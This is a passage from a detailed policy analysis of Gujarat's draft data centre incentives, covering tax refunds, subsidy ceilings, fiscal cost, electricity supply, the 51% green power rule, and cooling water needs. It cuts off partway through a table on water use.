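That could change under a draft national data centre policy reported by Business Standard. The electronics and IT ministry would probably ask the finance ministry to allow the credit on data centre construction, cooling and electrical systems. If the finance ministry agreed, Gujarat would pay fewer refunds, but the credits would reduce its tax receipts.

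Refunds also depend on where a company buys its equipment. Purchases from other states and from abroad carry integrated GST instead of SGST, and the central government collects it and later shares it out. According to the summaries, Gujarat will refund only SGST, so a developer that imported its chillers directly would have nothing to reclaim from the state, although it could buy them through a dealer registered there and pay SGST on that sale. Much of the specialised equipment in an AI data centre comes from abroad, so refunds could be far below 9% of what a project spends.

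A separate refund covers "net SGST", normally the tax left after credits, on eligible operational services consumed in the state for 20 years after a data centre opens. A company that spent ₹1,000 crore a year on maintenance, security and similar services from Gujarat firms could get back at most ₹90 crore a year. Electricity, its largest running cost, is exempt from GST, so there is no tax on it to refund.

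### The 75% ceiling and the 20-year payout

A project's combined financial incentives cannot exceed 75% of its eligible investment. Eligible investment is at most 80% of capital cost, so the incentives can cover at most 60% of that cost. No project can receive more than ₹45,000 crore, which lowers the maximum share for projects costing more than ₹75,000 crore.

The state also spreads the payments over 20 years. In any one year it will pay at most 5% of the "total eligible incentive amount" and carry the rest forward. Dasgupta and colleagues do not explain whether this total means the project's ceiling or the sum of its eventual claims. The ceiling would be much easier to use, because nobody can know the sum of the claims until the last electricity bill arrives. If the state uses the ceiling, the annual limit for a project entitled to the maximum would be ₹2,250 crore.

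Slow payment reduces the value of a subsidy, because a company could have invested the money or repaid debt with it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8%, which is roughly what a large Indian company pays to borrow, ₹100 due in one year is worth about ₹93 today, and ₹100 due in 20 years is worth ₹21. If the state pays 5% of a total at the end of each year for 20 years, the present value is

5% × (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.08 ≈ 49%

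of the face value. The figure would be 57% at a discount rate of 6% and 43% at 10%. A subsidy worth 60% of a project's cost on paper is therefore worth about 29% of it once the wait is taken into account.

Even this assumes that the company values the subsidy one year before the first payment, but an investor decides earlier, around the time of approval. If the first payment came four years after approval, the value at approval would fall to 39% of the total. The summaries do not give a starting date for the 20 years of payments. If payments started at approval, they would end before the last electricity subsidy claims arrived, because those subsidies run for 20 years from opening. The start of operations is a more workable date.

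### The 1 GW example

The table applies these rules to a 1 GW project at Dholera that costs ₹80,000 crore, including ₹500 crore for land. In the first results column, chips are a small part of the cost, and eligible investment reaches the ₹60,000 crore limit. In the second, chips take up half the budget, and eligible investment is about ₹40,000 crore. Both columns assume that the state refunds SGST at 9% on all eligible investment, which is close to the maximum possible refund.

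| Subsidy | Calculation | Few chips (₹ crore) | Chips are half the cost (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff subsidy | ₹911 crore × 20 years | 18,200 | 18,200 |
| Electricity duty refund | ₹820 crore × 20 years | 16,400 | 16,400 |
| SGST on equipment and buildings | 9% of eligible investment | 5,400 | 3,600 |
| SGST on services | ₹90 crore × 20 years | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Capital subsidy | 2.5% of eligible investment | 1,500 | 1,000 |
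| Interest subsidy | ₹25 crore × 10 years | 250 | 250 |
| Stamp duty and registration | 5.9% of ₹500 crore | 30 | 30 |
| **All claims** | | **43,600** | **41,300** |
| Ceiling | 75% of eligible investment | 45,000 | 30,000 |
| **Most the state would pay** | The lower of the two | **43,600** | **30,000** |
| Present value at 8% | 49% of the amount paid | 21,400 | 14,700 |

If the project has few chips, the claims come to just under the ceiling. Over two decades, the state would pay the equivalent of 54% of the project's cost, or about 27% in present value. Electricity accounts for four-fifths of the money. A site elsewhere in Gujarat would lose only the ₹1,500 crore capital subsidy, or about 3% of the total. If the developer bought all its equipment and materials from outside the state, there would be no SGST on them and the total would drop to ₹38,200 crore.

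The annual limit would delay some of these payments for many years. In a normal year of operation, the electricity subsidies, the SGST on services and the interest subsidy add up to about ₹1,850 crore. Under a limit of ₹2,250 crore, that leaves ₹400 crore a year to pay the other ₹6,900 crore in claims that the company built up during construction. At that pace the state would need about 17 years to clear them, so a developer that paid SGST on a transformer in 2028 could still be waiting for some of the refund in the 2040s.

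### When chips are expensive

When chips take up half the budget, the data centre uses as much electricity as before, but the ceiling falls by a third. The company could then collect only ₹30,000 crore of the ₹41,300 crore it claims. In effect, its subsidy would depend on the value of its buildings and equipment, and using more electricity would not increase it. On the assumptions in the table, the ceiling starts to reduce payments once chips and land make up more than about 28% of the ₹80,000 crore.

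But ₹80,000 crore, about US$8.4 billion at India Briefing's exchange rate, is probably too little to include the chips of an AI data centre. An IT load of 1 GW is about 8,300 Nvidia racks drawing 120 kW each. At US$3 million a rack, a plausible price, they would cost US$25 billion, or about ₹2.4 lakh crore, three times the state's figure for the entire project. L&T Vyoma's estimate of ₹100 crore per megawatt, as reported by DeshGujarat, is only a little higher than the state's, at ₹1 lakh crore for 1 GW. Both forecasts most likely cover the building, its power supply and its cooling, but not the computers, which customers would supply.

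In that case the project would cost about ₹3.2 lakh crore, of which ₹80,000 crore would go on things other than chips. Eligible investment would still reach ₹60,000 crore and the subsidies would be the same as in the first column, but they would be a much smaller share of the total cost, about 14%. The first column is therefore the better guide for a large AI campus, even though it is full of chips. The second fits a site with a cheaper building, or one where the ₹80,000 crore includes more modest computers.

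Under Gujarat's general industrial policy, announced shortly before, companies instead choose their own mix of capital, interest and power subsidies, according to EY's *Decoding Viksit Gujarat Industrial Policy 2026* (2026). A table by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2026), lists power subsidies of ₹1 or ₹2 a unit for five to twelve years, capped at 20% of fixed capital investment. The largest projects must also create at least 3,000 jobs for an investment of ₹10,000 crore and 500 more for each further ₹5,000 crore. An ₹80,000 crore project would need 10,000 employees, far more than a data centre of that size would normally hire. The summaries of the data centre policy mention neither an employment condition nor a separate limit on the tariff subsidy.

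### The cost of 7.5 GW

If companies built the full 7.5 GW and used it as in the 1 GW example, the tariff subsidy alone would cost about ₹6,800 crore a year, or ₹1.4 lakh crore over 20 years. Adding every other subsidy at the level in the table's first column would bring the total to ₹3.3 lakh crore, an average of ₹16,400 crore a year. If chips made up half of every project's spending of ₹80,000 crore per gigawatt, the ceiling would limit the total to about ₹2.25 lakh crore, or ₹11,300 crore a year.

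The number of projects could matter as much as their total size, because each one can receive at most ₹45,000 crore. Eight projects of about 940 MW would fill the 7.5 GW quota and could receive up to ₹3.6 lakh crore in total, compared with ₹1.35 lakh crore for three projects of 2.5 GW. The state therefore has a financial reason to prefer a few very large campuses, while developers have a reason to stay below 1 GW or split larger plans into several projects.

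These are large sums even for one of India's richer states. PRS Legislative Research puts Gujarat's spending for 2026-27, excluding debt repayment, at ₹3.6 lakh crore. The tariff subsidy would be 1.9% of that, and all the data centre subsidies together about 4.5%. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Accounts at a Glance* (2026) lists a budget of ₹30,314 crore for all state subsidies this year, and preliminary spending of ₹27,770 crore the year before. The tariff subsidy for data centres would add more than a fifth to this year's subsidy budget.

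Farmers are the main recipients of subsidised power in Gujarat today. PRS puts the cost of their free electricity this year at ₹7,926 crore. IMPRI, an Indian policy research institute, gives a wider figure of ₹14,870 crore for power subsidies in the agriculture department's budget. A subsidy of ₹1 a unit for perhaps eight or ten data centre campuses would cost 86% of the first amount, or 46% of the second.

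The yearly cost would rise through the 2030s as more buildings came into use, and Gujarat's economy will have grown by then. The tariff subsidy for 7.5 GW equals 0.2% of the state's expected output of ₹33.2 lakh crore in 2026-27. If output grew by 10% a year in current prices for ten years, the same amount would be 0.08%. The state also has room to borrow, since it plans a deficit of 2% of output this year and the national Finance Commission recommends a limit of 3% for states. Even the full ₹16,400 crore a year, about 0.5% of today's output, would fit within that gap.

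The subsidy bill would be harder to manage if the state supported more than 7.5 GW. If it supported all 24 GW of proposals received by November, the tariff subsidy alone would cost about ₹21,900 crore a year, nearly three-quarters of what Gujarat now budgets for all its subsidies.

### Who pays

The state appears not to have published an estimate of the policy's cost. IANS's reports of the August notification and of Modhwadia's answer to the Assembly's question about the incentives don't include one. The finance department has very probably calculated one, since the state's similar resolution on multinational companies' service centres needed that department's agreement. Gujarat did give a figure for its new industrial policy, which The Secretariat reported as around ₹2.5 lakh crore of incentives over 15 years, against a target of ₹10 lakh crore of investment. That is 25% of the investment,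 while the data centre subsidies could reach 54% if the state's forecast of ₹6 lakh crore is right.

The cost would fall mainly on Gujarat's taxpayers, but not all of it is new spending. The state must fund the tariff, capital and interest subsidies from its other revenue. On the assumptions in the table's first column, these make up about ₹1.5 lakh crore of the ₹3.3 lakh crore for 7.5 GW. The remaining ₹1.8 lakh crore consists of taxes on the projects, which the state would refund or never collect. Refunding a data centre's electricity duty loses the state money only if the company would have come to Gujarat without the subsidies. The refund of SGST on machinery partly replaces a tax credit that would have reduced the state's receipts anyway.

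Other electricity consumers should not have to pay for the ₹1 subsidy. Under India's Electricity Act of 2003, a state that wants a utility to charge some customers less must compensate the utility in advance. Gujarat could also bypass the utility and pay the data centre directly. Some of the money would go to the central government, because India generally taxes such subsidies as business income. A company that paid corporate tax at about 25% would keep about 75 paise of each rupee.

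Later governments will make most of the payments, because projects approved before August 2029 will have received little or no tariff subsidy by then and could be owed it until the 2050s. The carry-forward rule also lets the state delay paying claims that exceed the annual limit. The summaries include no provision for interest on the delayed amounts, so the developer would bear the cost of the delay, probably by borrowing.

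## Electricity supply and the 51% green rule

At the ratios of the 1 GW example, the 7.5 GW of IT load that Gujarat is willing to subsidise would draw

7.5 GW × 0.8 × 1.3 = 7.8 GW

on average, or about 68 TWh a year. With every computer at full power, the draw would reach 9.75 GW. Much of this electricity would have to come from power plants that do not exist yet.

### The load and Gujarat's power system

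Gujarat's electricity demand peaked at about 28.9 GW in July 2026, according to the website OmnicorePlus. The figure is plausible because the Central Electricity Authority, the central government's electricity planning body, forecasts a peak of 29.9 GW for 2026-27 in its *Resource Adequacy Plan for Transmission System of Gujarat*. The data centres' average draw would equal 27% of the July peak.

The data centres' share of annual consumption would be larger, because they use nearly as much power at night as during the day, while most other demand drops at night. According to a personal blog by yksharma1958 (2026), *Gujarat is leading state in India*, the state's supply was 145.7 TWh in the financial year 2024. The data centres would add 47% to that, or about 40% to today's supply if it has since grown by 5% a year. If companies built all 24 GW of the proposals received by November, the data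 centres would draw 25 GW on average, close to the state's peak demand in 2024.

Gujarat will not have to supply all 7.5 GW at once. The Central Electricity Authority expects the state's peak demand to reach 37.8 GW in 2029-30 and 56.3 GW in 2034-35, but this forecast predates the policy and so cannot account for the new target.

The state cited nearly 74 GW of installed capacity as a reason to invest when it notified the policy, IANS reported. That is more than nine times the data centres' average draw, but installed capacity is the combined maximum output of all plants, and they never all reach their maximum at the same time. The table applies the Central Electricity Authority's planning assumptions for a June evening to Gujarat's plants. The wind and solar capacities are the blog's figures for 2026 and the others are official figures for March 2025, so the total is somewhat below 74 GW.

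| Type of plant | Capacity (GW) | Share available on a June evening | Available (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 25.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Coal and lignite | 16.1 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Wind | 14.8 | 70% | 10.4 |
| Gas | 6.9 | 30% | 2.1 |
| Hydro, including pumped storage | 2.0 | 60-90% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear | 1.8 | 80% | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **about 67** | | **about 28** |

Less than half the capacity would be available even in June, when the monsoon brings strong wind. The same plan assumes that wind farms produce only 10% of their capacity on a February afternoon. On an evening with that little wind, less than 20 GW would be available.

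Some of that power also belongs to other states. Tata Power's 4,000 MW Coastal Gujarat plant, a quarter of the coal capacity in the table, supplies five states. Power Line's *Demand Uptick* (2026) reports that the central government invoked the Electricity Act to order the plant to run from April 2026.

The state utility, Gujarat Urja Vikas Nigam Limited (GUVNL), has long-term contracts for more than 21.5 GW of conventional capacity and nearly 16.8 GW of renewables. According to SolarQuarter's *GERC approves GUVNL's short term power procurement* (2026), it still forecasts a shortfall of up to 4.1 GW in March 2027, when demand should peak at around 24.4 GW. It plans to cover the shortfall with short-term purchases. The data centres will arrive later, but they would add a round-the-clock load almost twice the size of that shortfall.

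Solar power shifts the shortage to the evening. On 19 December 2025, solar plants supplied a record 9.7 GW to GUVNL's grid, but the state still had to buy 765 MW from the power exchange for the evening peak, according to DeshGujarat's *Gujarat records nearly 10,000 MW solar power generation to support electricity demand* (2025). Gujarat has eased the problem by moving much of its farmers' water pumping to the daytime. Data centres have less freedom to shift their demand. Operators can postpone some AI training, but users expect answers at night too, and chips that cost billions of dollars lose money when idle.

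### Connecting a campus to the grid

The state promises to "facilitate" two feeders for each data centre, the high-voltage lines that supply its substation, but leaves open who pays for them and when they will be ready. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the feeders must be independent and "electrically diverse", and can come from the state or the national transmission network. In practice, they should not share upstream equipment, so that a single fault cannot cut both. For full protection, each must be able to carry the whole load, which is 1.3 GW for the 1 GW example at full power.

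At Dholera, the state's preferred location, the planned grid connections are small compared with the policy's 7.5 GW target. The Central Electricity Authority lists a 400 kV substation there, due by 2026-27, with 1,500 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of transformer capacity, enough to deliver about 1.4 GW. A single 1 GW campus at full power would use most of that, limiting what is left for the factories the city also hopes to attract.

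A backup supply is to come from Vataman, north of Dholera, where the national grid company, Powergrid, is adding transformers. The Central Electricity Authority's *36th NCT MoM* (2026), the minutes of a December 2025 meeting of the National Committee on Transmission, describe how the cancellation of a wind farm nearly stopped this work. Planners had included the main transformers in a scheme for 500 MW of offshore wind. After the wind farm's tender was dropped, the power ministry asked Powergrid not to go ahead with the scheme. The committee then separated the ₹308 crore Vataman project from the scheme and kept the original deadline of March 2026. The authority's plan for Gujarat gives 2027-28 as the likely date. The final link to Dholera will have 1,000 MVA of transformer capacity, too little to back up a full 1 GW campus.

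Power Peak Digest reports that the transmission company in Andhra Pradesh, on India's east coast, has gone further and designed a network for more than 15 GW of data centre load by 2034. The network would serve 16 projects with about 9.1 GW of IT load. Gujarat may be preparing something similar, but its transmission plans described here predate the policy.

A consumer that needs at least 50 MW can also connect directly to the interstate grid. It then pays for its own line and any grid reinforcement the connection needs. In November 2025, in a case about Navinal, near Gujarat's Mundra port, the central electricity regulator ruled that this includes transformers at the interstate substation. The company that plans the interstate grid proposed charging each such customer ₹30 lakh (₹3 million) per megawatt, according to the Central Electricity Authority. The transmission committee replied that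 it had no mandate to set the price. At the proposed rate, a 1.3 GW connection would cost ₹390 crore, or about 0.5% of the ₹80,000 crore assumed earlier for a 1 GW project.

The larger risk is that the grid company builds lines for customers who never use them. Interstate lines cost about ₹1 crore per megawatt, but a developer's guarantee was only ₹2 lakh per megawatt. For 1.3 GW, the company would spend ₹1,300 crore and hold a guarantee of ₹26 crore, and the grid's other users would pay the difference if the customers never came.

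Gujarat's grid planners recently prepared for demand from another industry, green hydrogen, which producers make by splitting water with renewable electricity. They designed part of the grid for 9.25 GW of hydrogen plants near the ports of Mundra and Kandla, but by December 2025 they had received one application, for 0.575 GW. In February 2026, Power Peak Digest's *NCT backs transmission schemes for 25.5 GW renewable evacuation in Gujarat* (2026) reported that the National Committee on Transmission (NCT) had reconsidered its assumptions and recommended ₹24,048 crore of lines to carry renewable power from Gujarat to other states.

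The data centres' full load of 9.75 GW almost exactly equals the missing hydrogen load, so they could use some of the renewable power planned for it. The match is imperfect because Mundra and Kandla are about 200 km or more west of Dholera, and hydrogen plants can run mostly during daylight, while data centres need power day and night.

National forecasts of data centre demand carry the same uncertainty. On 27 July 2026, the power ministry told Parliament that AI data centres would add 26.3 GW of load by 2031-32, when India's peak demand should exceed 380 GW, according to S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026). The government's March estimate was 13.56 GW. BTW Media's *India projects 26.3GW AI data centre load by 2032* reports that the new figure is based on proposals companies have submitted to the states. Some projects are probably counted more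 than once, since developers approach several states. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects India to have 12 GW of operating data centre capacity by 2030, according to Energetica India's *India's AI data centre boom set to add 26.3 GW load*.

Outlook Business, citing the newspaper Mint, reports that the Central Electricity Authority will tell states and utilities to include data centres in their supply plans. Gujarat will find it hard to decide how much of the 24 GW to include. Finished campuses may wait for a connection if planners assume too little, but other customers could pay for unused lines if they assume too much.

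### Buying the electricity

The simplest way for a data centre to get power is to become a customer of the local utility, which charges a price set by the state regulator and has to find enough electricity to supply it. For a 1 GW campus, the utility would have to sign new long-term contracts to serve a single customer, and it would still be bound by them if that customer closed or switched supplier.

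The policy also permits open access, which lets a large consumer choose its own supplier and pay to have the power carried over the public grid. A company could contract with a wind farm in Kutch, in the west of the state, and use the power at Dholera. Besides the transmission charge, it would normally pay the utility two surcharges. The ₹1 subsidy roughly offsets the first, the additional surcharge. The second, the cross-subsidy surcharge, replaces what large customers contribute towards cheap electricity for farmers and poor households.

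Companies can avoid these surcharges by generating their own power. Under India's captive generation rules, the users of a plant must own at least 26% of it and consume at least 51% of its output, a threshold unrelated to the 51% green rule. A data centre could therefore take a 26% stake in a solar farm while a specialist developer owns the rest. Several users can also share a plant, which is then called group captive. IBA lists captive and group captive plants among the likely arrangements for green data centres, and warns developers to allow for changes in the rules and charges during a project's life.

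The third route is a distribution licence, which would make the data centre, or a company that develops infrastructure with it, an electricity utility. The licensee could buy power wholesale and supply the campus over its own network, but it would also take on a utility's duties, including the legal renewable obligation on all the power it sells. Indian law lets the Gujarat Electricity Regulatory Commission license more than one distributor in the same area if each has its own network. Andhra Pradesh's cabinet has approved such a licence for Google's US$15 billion data centre project, according to Power Peak Digest.

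A licence makes most sense for a park with several data centres, but it might complicate the subsidies. The state designed the ₹1 per unit subsidy for consumers of electricity, so if a park's developer held the licence and its tenants used the power, the state would have to decide which of them could claim it.

### What the 51% rule covers

Deputy Chief Minister Sanghavi called the green share mandatory on launch day, according to IANS's *Dholera aims to become world's largest data centre city* (2026). The published summaries word the rule differently. Dasgupta and colleagues apply the 51% to electricity consumed "for operations", while India Briefing, IBA and Mercom India's *Gujarat Mandates 51% Renewable Power for Data Centers Under New Policy* refer to "core" operations, which may be narrower.

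If "core operations" means only the computers, the rule leaves out cooling and other overheads. At a PUE of 1.3, 51% of the computers' electricity is 39% of the site's total, so the green requirement for 7.5 GW would fall from 35 TWh a year to 27 TWh. But "core" probably also includes cooling, since the computers cannot run without it, and leaves out uses such as offices and staff housing. In that case the two wordings give almost the same result. The calculations below use the site's total consumption.

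None of the summaries lists which sources count as "green and renewable". Solar, wind and biomass almost certainly do. Hydropower probably does too, because India's national renewable rules include it. Nuclear power may not, because it emits almost no carbon dioxide but is not renewable, and the phrase could be read as requiring power to be both green and renewable.

How a company may buy green power matters more than these definitions. Direct contracts with solar or wind farms clearly fit the rule. A company could also pay the utility a premium for green electricity, or buy renewable energy certificates, each of which lets the buyer claim one megawatt-hour of renewable generation without receiving the power. The word "sourced" suggests that certificates alone are not enough, but it is not conclusive.

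The rule would be very weak if the state let data centres count the renewable share of the ordinary electricity they buy from a utility. If that share reached 43%, a company would need to buy only 14% of its electricity separately from green sources. The other 86% would come from the utility, and the renewable part of it would equal about 37% of the company's electricity, bringing the total to 51%.

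### Measurement, checks and penalties

The summaries also give no period over which a company must reach 51%. A yearly average is most likely, because it is easiest to administer and India's national obligation works that way. Under a yearly rule, a company could use coal power every night if it used enough solar power during the day. An hourly rule would require 51% green power in every hour, including on windless winter nights.

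Hourly matching would be technically possible. India's grid operators schedule and settle electricity in 15-minute blocks, and the policy requires meters that meet the national and state grid codes. The state's grid control centre would therefore have detailed records of any power a company bought through open access. Certificates and green tariffs would be harder to match by the hour.

Neither Dasgupta and colleagues nor India Briefing says who would check compliance or mentions a penalty. The science and technology department would probably ask for proof when a company claims its subsidies. This would give the state a strong means of enforcement, since the tariff subsidy alone is worth ₹911 crore a year in the 1 GW example. A company that reached 48% in a year with poor wind might lose a proportionate part of that year's payment, all of it, or its eligibility for the whole 20 years.

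IBA advises parties to state in their contracts whether renewable use is a condition, a continuing promise, a target or only a matter for reporting. Banks would want to know which applies, because they may lend against the expected subsidies. The question is just as important when a landlord claims the subsidy but its tenants decide how much power to use. IBA also expects Indian states to phase in such requirements.

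### How much green power that is

For the full 7.5 GW, 51% of consumption is about 35 TWh a year. A solar farm produces much less than its maximum on average because of nights, clouds and low sun. At a capacity factor of 22%, meaning that it produces 22% of what it would at constant full output, the requirement is

35 TWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.22) ≈ 18 GW of solar.

This is about 70% of all the solar capacity in Gujarat in early 2026. Plants on better sites would need less capacity to supply the same electricity. According to Power Peak Digest, solar plants run by Adani Green, India's largest renewable power company, generated 24.0% of their maximum possible output, while its wind plants generated 26.6% and its hybrid plants, which combine the two, generated 35.2%. At those rates, the data centres would need roughly 17 GW of solar, 15 GW of wind or 11 GW of hybrid plants. Adani Green sold 37.6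 TWh from all its plants in the financial year 2026, slightly more than the data centres would require.

Gujarat has the sites to build this much. The Central Electricity Authority plans on the state adding 53 GW of solar and 30 GW of wind between 2027 and 2035. Much of that power is meant for other states or for demand that Gujarat already expects, so data centres would either compete for it or need more capacity to be built.

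### What the rule adds to existing law

Indian law already requires utilities, open access consumers and companies that generate their own power to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources. This share, called the Renewable Consumption Obligation, rises from 29.91% in 2024-25 to 43.33% in 2029-30, according to Energetica India's *Govt. Updates Renewable Energy Consumption Rules for Electricity Consumers* (2025). King Stubb & Kasiva's *Revised Renewable Consumption Obligation (RCO) Guidelines, 2025* (2025) explains that the current version dates from 27 September 2025 and is based on the Energy Conservation Act of 2001, which provides for penalties.

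For open access and captive users, the obligation applies only to electricity from sources other than the local utility, which is responsible for the renewable share of what it sells. According to Construction World's *Gujarat Regulator Notifies Renewable Energy Procurement Rules until 2030*, Gujarat's 2025 regulations similarly exempt ordinary retail customers unless the central government has designated them as large energy users.

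How much the policy adds therefore depends on how a data centre buys its power. If it buys everything through open access, the law will already require 43.33% of its power to be renewable in 2029-30, so the policy adds less than 8 percentage points, or about 5 TWh a year if all 68 TWh is bought this way. A data centre that buys everything from the utility would normally have no renewable target of its own, so the whole 51% is new, or about 35 TWh a year on the same 68 TWh.

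Even the extra purchases may not increase India's total renewable generation. Under the national green open access rules of 2022, the local utility can count towards its own target any renewable power that a large consumer buys beyond the consumer's obligation. If that still applies under the 2025 framework, a data centre that raised its renewable share from 43% to 51% would allow its utility to buy less green power elsewhere. The state could prevent this by barring utilities from counting the renewable power that data centres buy to comply with the policy.

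The fixed percentage will also matter less over time, because the national obligation rises by an average of 2.7 percentage points a year until 2029-30. The government has not yet set later targets, but at a similar pace the legal minimum would pass 51% in about 2033. A project approved in July 2029 might open that year and collect green-linked subsidies until 2053, but once the minimum passed 51%, it would not have to do more than the law required of any other open access customer.

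The policy would be more demanding if the state required companies to buy from new plants. Otherwise, a data centre could sign a contract with an old solar farm that had supplied households, and the utility might replace that power with coal. Gujarat's regulations already impose a similar condition on utilities and other obligated buyers, which must meet their wind and hydro quotas from projects completed after March 2024. However, 35 TWh is too much to buy from existing plants alone, so most of the supply would have to be new anyway.

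Google's data centre in Andhra Pradesh will run entirely on clean energy, according to Vision IAS. Maharashtra required 100% green power for the core operations of its data centre parks until June 2026, when it cut the requirement to 51%. Gujarat launched its policy with the same figure a month later. IBA attributes Maharashtra's cut to the difficulty of supplying renewable power around the clock and to limits on storage and open access. A claim of 100% usually refers to a yearly total, so a company that makes it may still use coal power at night.

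### The other 49%

The policy allows the other 49% of the electricity, about 33 TWh a year, to come from any source. In Gujarat much of it would probably be coal power, particularly at night. Indian coal plants emit a little under a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so if coal supplied all of it, the data centres would cause about 32 million tonnes of emissions a year, roughly 1% of India's current total. The 1 GW example would account for 4.3 million tonnes of that. If the 49% came from the average Indian grid mix instead, at about 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the data centres would cause about 23 million tonnes a year.

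India still burns more coal when demand is high. S&P Global (2026) reported that during a series of heatwaves in April to June 2026, electricity consumption rose 13.2% from a year earlier and coal generation rose 8.4%. Gujarat also intends to add 3.2 GW of coal capacity at three existing power stations by 2034-35. The non-green share of the data centres' demand would average 3.8 GW, more than these new units could supply.

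Yearly accounting makes a site look greener than its hour-by-hour supply. Suppose the 1 GW data centre in the example bought exactly 51% of its power from 2.4 GW of solar farms. On an average day, if sunlight rose and fell smoothly, the farms would produce more than the site's 1.04 GW demand for nearly seven hours around midday. Other customers would use the surplus, but the data centre would still count it towards its 51%. Only about 40% of the site's electricity would be solar power used as it was produced, and it would have no solar power at night.

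The surplus has some value for the climate if it replaces coal power elsewhere. That becomes less certain as Gujarat builds more solar, because the grid cannot always use or carry the midday output. pv magazine India's *India's solar generation rose 24% YoY in Q4 FY 2025-26* (2026) reports that Gujarat had the highest renewable curtailment in India in January to March 2026, meaning that grid operators ordered its solar and wind plants to produce less than they could. Data centres near the plants could use some of this power, but the amounts are still small. All the curtailment reported for India in that quarter, about 0.2 TWh, would run the 1 GW example for eight days.

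### What it would take to supply green power at night

Batteries could store the midday surplus for the evening. In the example, they would need to deliver about 2.8 GWh a day for the data centre to use the 51% green electricity it had bought. That is twice the battery capacity that Adani Green brought into operation at Khavda, its large solar and wind site in Kutch, in the financial year 2026. The batteries would run the data centre for less than three hours after sunset.

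To reach 100%, the site would need nearly twice as much solar capacity and about five times as much storage, roughly 14 GWh a day, because batteries would have to power it all night. Charging losses and cloudy monsoon weeks would raise both figures. The best argument for a rule near 50% is that a data centre can use most of its solar power directly up to that point, but nearly every additional unit has to pass through a battery.

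Wind reduces the need for storage. The Central Electricity Authority assumes that Gujarat's wind farms produce 70% of their capacity on a June evening and 50% in the afternoon. Winter remains the weak season. Offshore wind would help because it tends to be steadier, but Power Peak Digest reports that 5 GW of it off Gujarat is on hold in the national transmission plan because of its cost.

Indian auction prices suggest that more reliable renewable power has become affordable. In 2024 and 2025, developers offered renewable electricity with guaranteed delivery for most of the day at roughly ₹4.3 to ₹5 a unit, compared with about ₹2.5 for ordinary solar power. In September 2025, an auction at Morena in Madhya Pradesh produced a price of ₹2.70 a unit for solar with batteries that cover the morning and evening peaks. These prices exclude most of the charges for delivering power to the customer,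 and "round-the-clock" contracts generally let the supplier fall short in some hours.

If firm green power costs about ₹2 a unit more than plain solar, using it for the whole 51% would cost the 1 GW example around ₹930 crore more a year. That is almost the same as its tariff subsidy, so the state could ask for green power at night in return for the ₹1 per unit and leave the developer about as well off as with plain solar and no subsidy. The extra annual cost is also only about 0.3% of the ₹3.2 lakh crore that a 1 GW campus would cost with its AI chips. Operators of such campuses could afford a stricter rule, but some might choose Maharashtra instead if Gujarat alone imposed one.

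## Water and cooling

In the 1 GW example, the computers give off 19.2 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, which the operator has to move outdoors. The cooling method determines how much water the site needs and part of its electricity bill.

### How data centres get rid of heat

In a conventional data centre, fans blow air through the racks and then over coils filled with cold water, which absorbs the heat. In an AI data centre, liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs most of the heat. In both cases, the liquid usually circulates in a closed loop, and the operator only replaces small losses. A site's water use depends mainly on the equipment that removes heat from this loop at the edge of the building.

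An evaporative cooling tower sprays warm water into moving air. Each litre that evaporates removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 litres. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain some of it regularly, which raises the total to nearly 2 litres per kilowatt-hour.

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air across sealed pipes, which uses almost no water but cannot cool the liquid inside below the temperature of the air. On a May afternoon near Ahmedabad, the air might be at 42°C with 25% humidity. A dry cooler would then deliver liquid at about 50°C and a cooling tower at about 30°C. Air-cooled computers need colder water than either can supply, so both kinds of site also use chillers. In that heat, a chiller might move three units of heat per unit of electricity with a dry cooler, or five or six with a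 cooling tower.

Cooling towers save less electricity during the monsoon because less water evaporates into humid air. They save the most in the hot, dry months before the monsoon, when water is scarcest.

Newer AI chips may ease this trade-off. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin racks to be cooled with water at 45°C. A dry cooler can supply water at that temperature for most of the year even in Gujarat, so operators would need chillers only in the hottest hours. Storage, network equipment and ordinary cloud servers still need cooler air.

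### What the policy offers

The state promises data centres uninterrupted water "up to the doorstep", Dasgupta and colleagues write. It also subsidises captive desalination plants, which a data centre company builds to turn seawater into fresh water for its own use. The subsidy is 20% of the plant's capital cost, excluding land, or ₹2 crore per million litres a day (MLD), whichever is lower. It covers up to 20 MLD for each gigawatt of data centre capacity, so the most a 1 GW project can receive is

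20 MLD × ₹2 crore = ₹40 crore.

For 7.5 GW, the limits are 150 MLD of plant capacity and ₹300 crore of support. This support is small compared with the tariff subsidy, which would pay the 1 GW example ₹40 crore every 16 days, and it counts towards the overall limit on a project's incentives. A project of the minimum size, 150 MW, could get at most ₹6 crore for a 3 MLD plant, and plants that small usually cost more per litre.

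The ₹2 crore limit applies when a plant costs more than ₹10 crore per MLD. Gujarat's industrial development corporation spent ₹881 crore on a 100 MLD plant at Dahej, across the gulf from Dholera, according to The Hindu's *Gujarat sets up desalination plant for industries in Dahej*. At that price per MLD, a 20 MLD plant would earn a subsidy of ₹35 crore. Costs have probably risen since the Dahej plant opened in 2022. Kharade's *Mumbai Desalination Project* reports that Mumbai approved a ₹2,241 crore contract for a 200 MLD plant in November 2026, or ₹11.2 crore per MLD. Koppikar's *Why Does Mumbai Need Desalination Plants Except As Vanity Projects?* puts the same project at ₹3,900 crore, perhaps because it includes more than the contract. The subsidy would cover 18% of a plant's cost at the contract price and 10% at the higher figure.

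### Is 20 MLD per gigawatt realistic?

The industry measures water use in litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computers. For the 1 GW example, dividing 20 million litres a day (20 MLD) by 19.2 million kilowatt-hours a day gives about one litre per kilowatt-hour.

Large cloud companies report much lower averages. Amazon's data centres used about 0.15 litres per unit in 2024, and Microsoft's used about 0.30 in its 2024 financial year. But many of their sites are in cool places where outside air provides much of the cooling. Microsoft's figure for Asia and the Pacific in its 2021 financial year was 1.65 litres, which may be a better guide to older designs in hot climates. The table applies these rates to Gujarat.

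| Basis | Litres per unit of IT electricity | 1 GW example (MLD) | 7.5 GW (MLD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, worldwide, 2024 | 0.15 | 3 | 22 |
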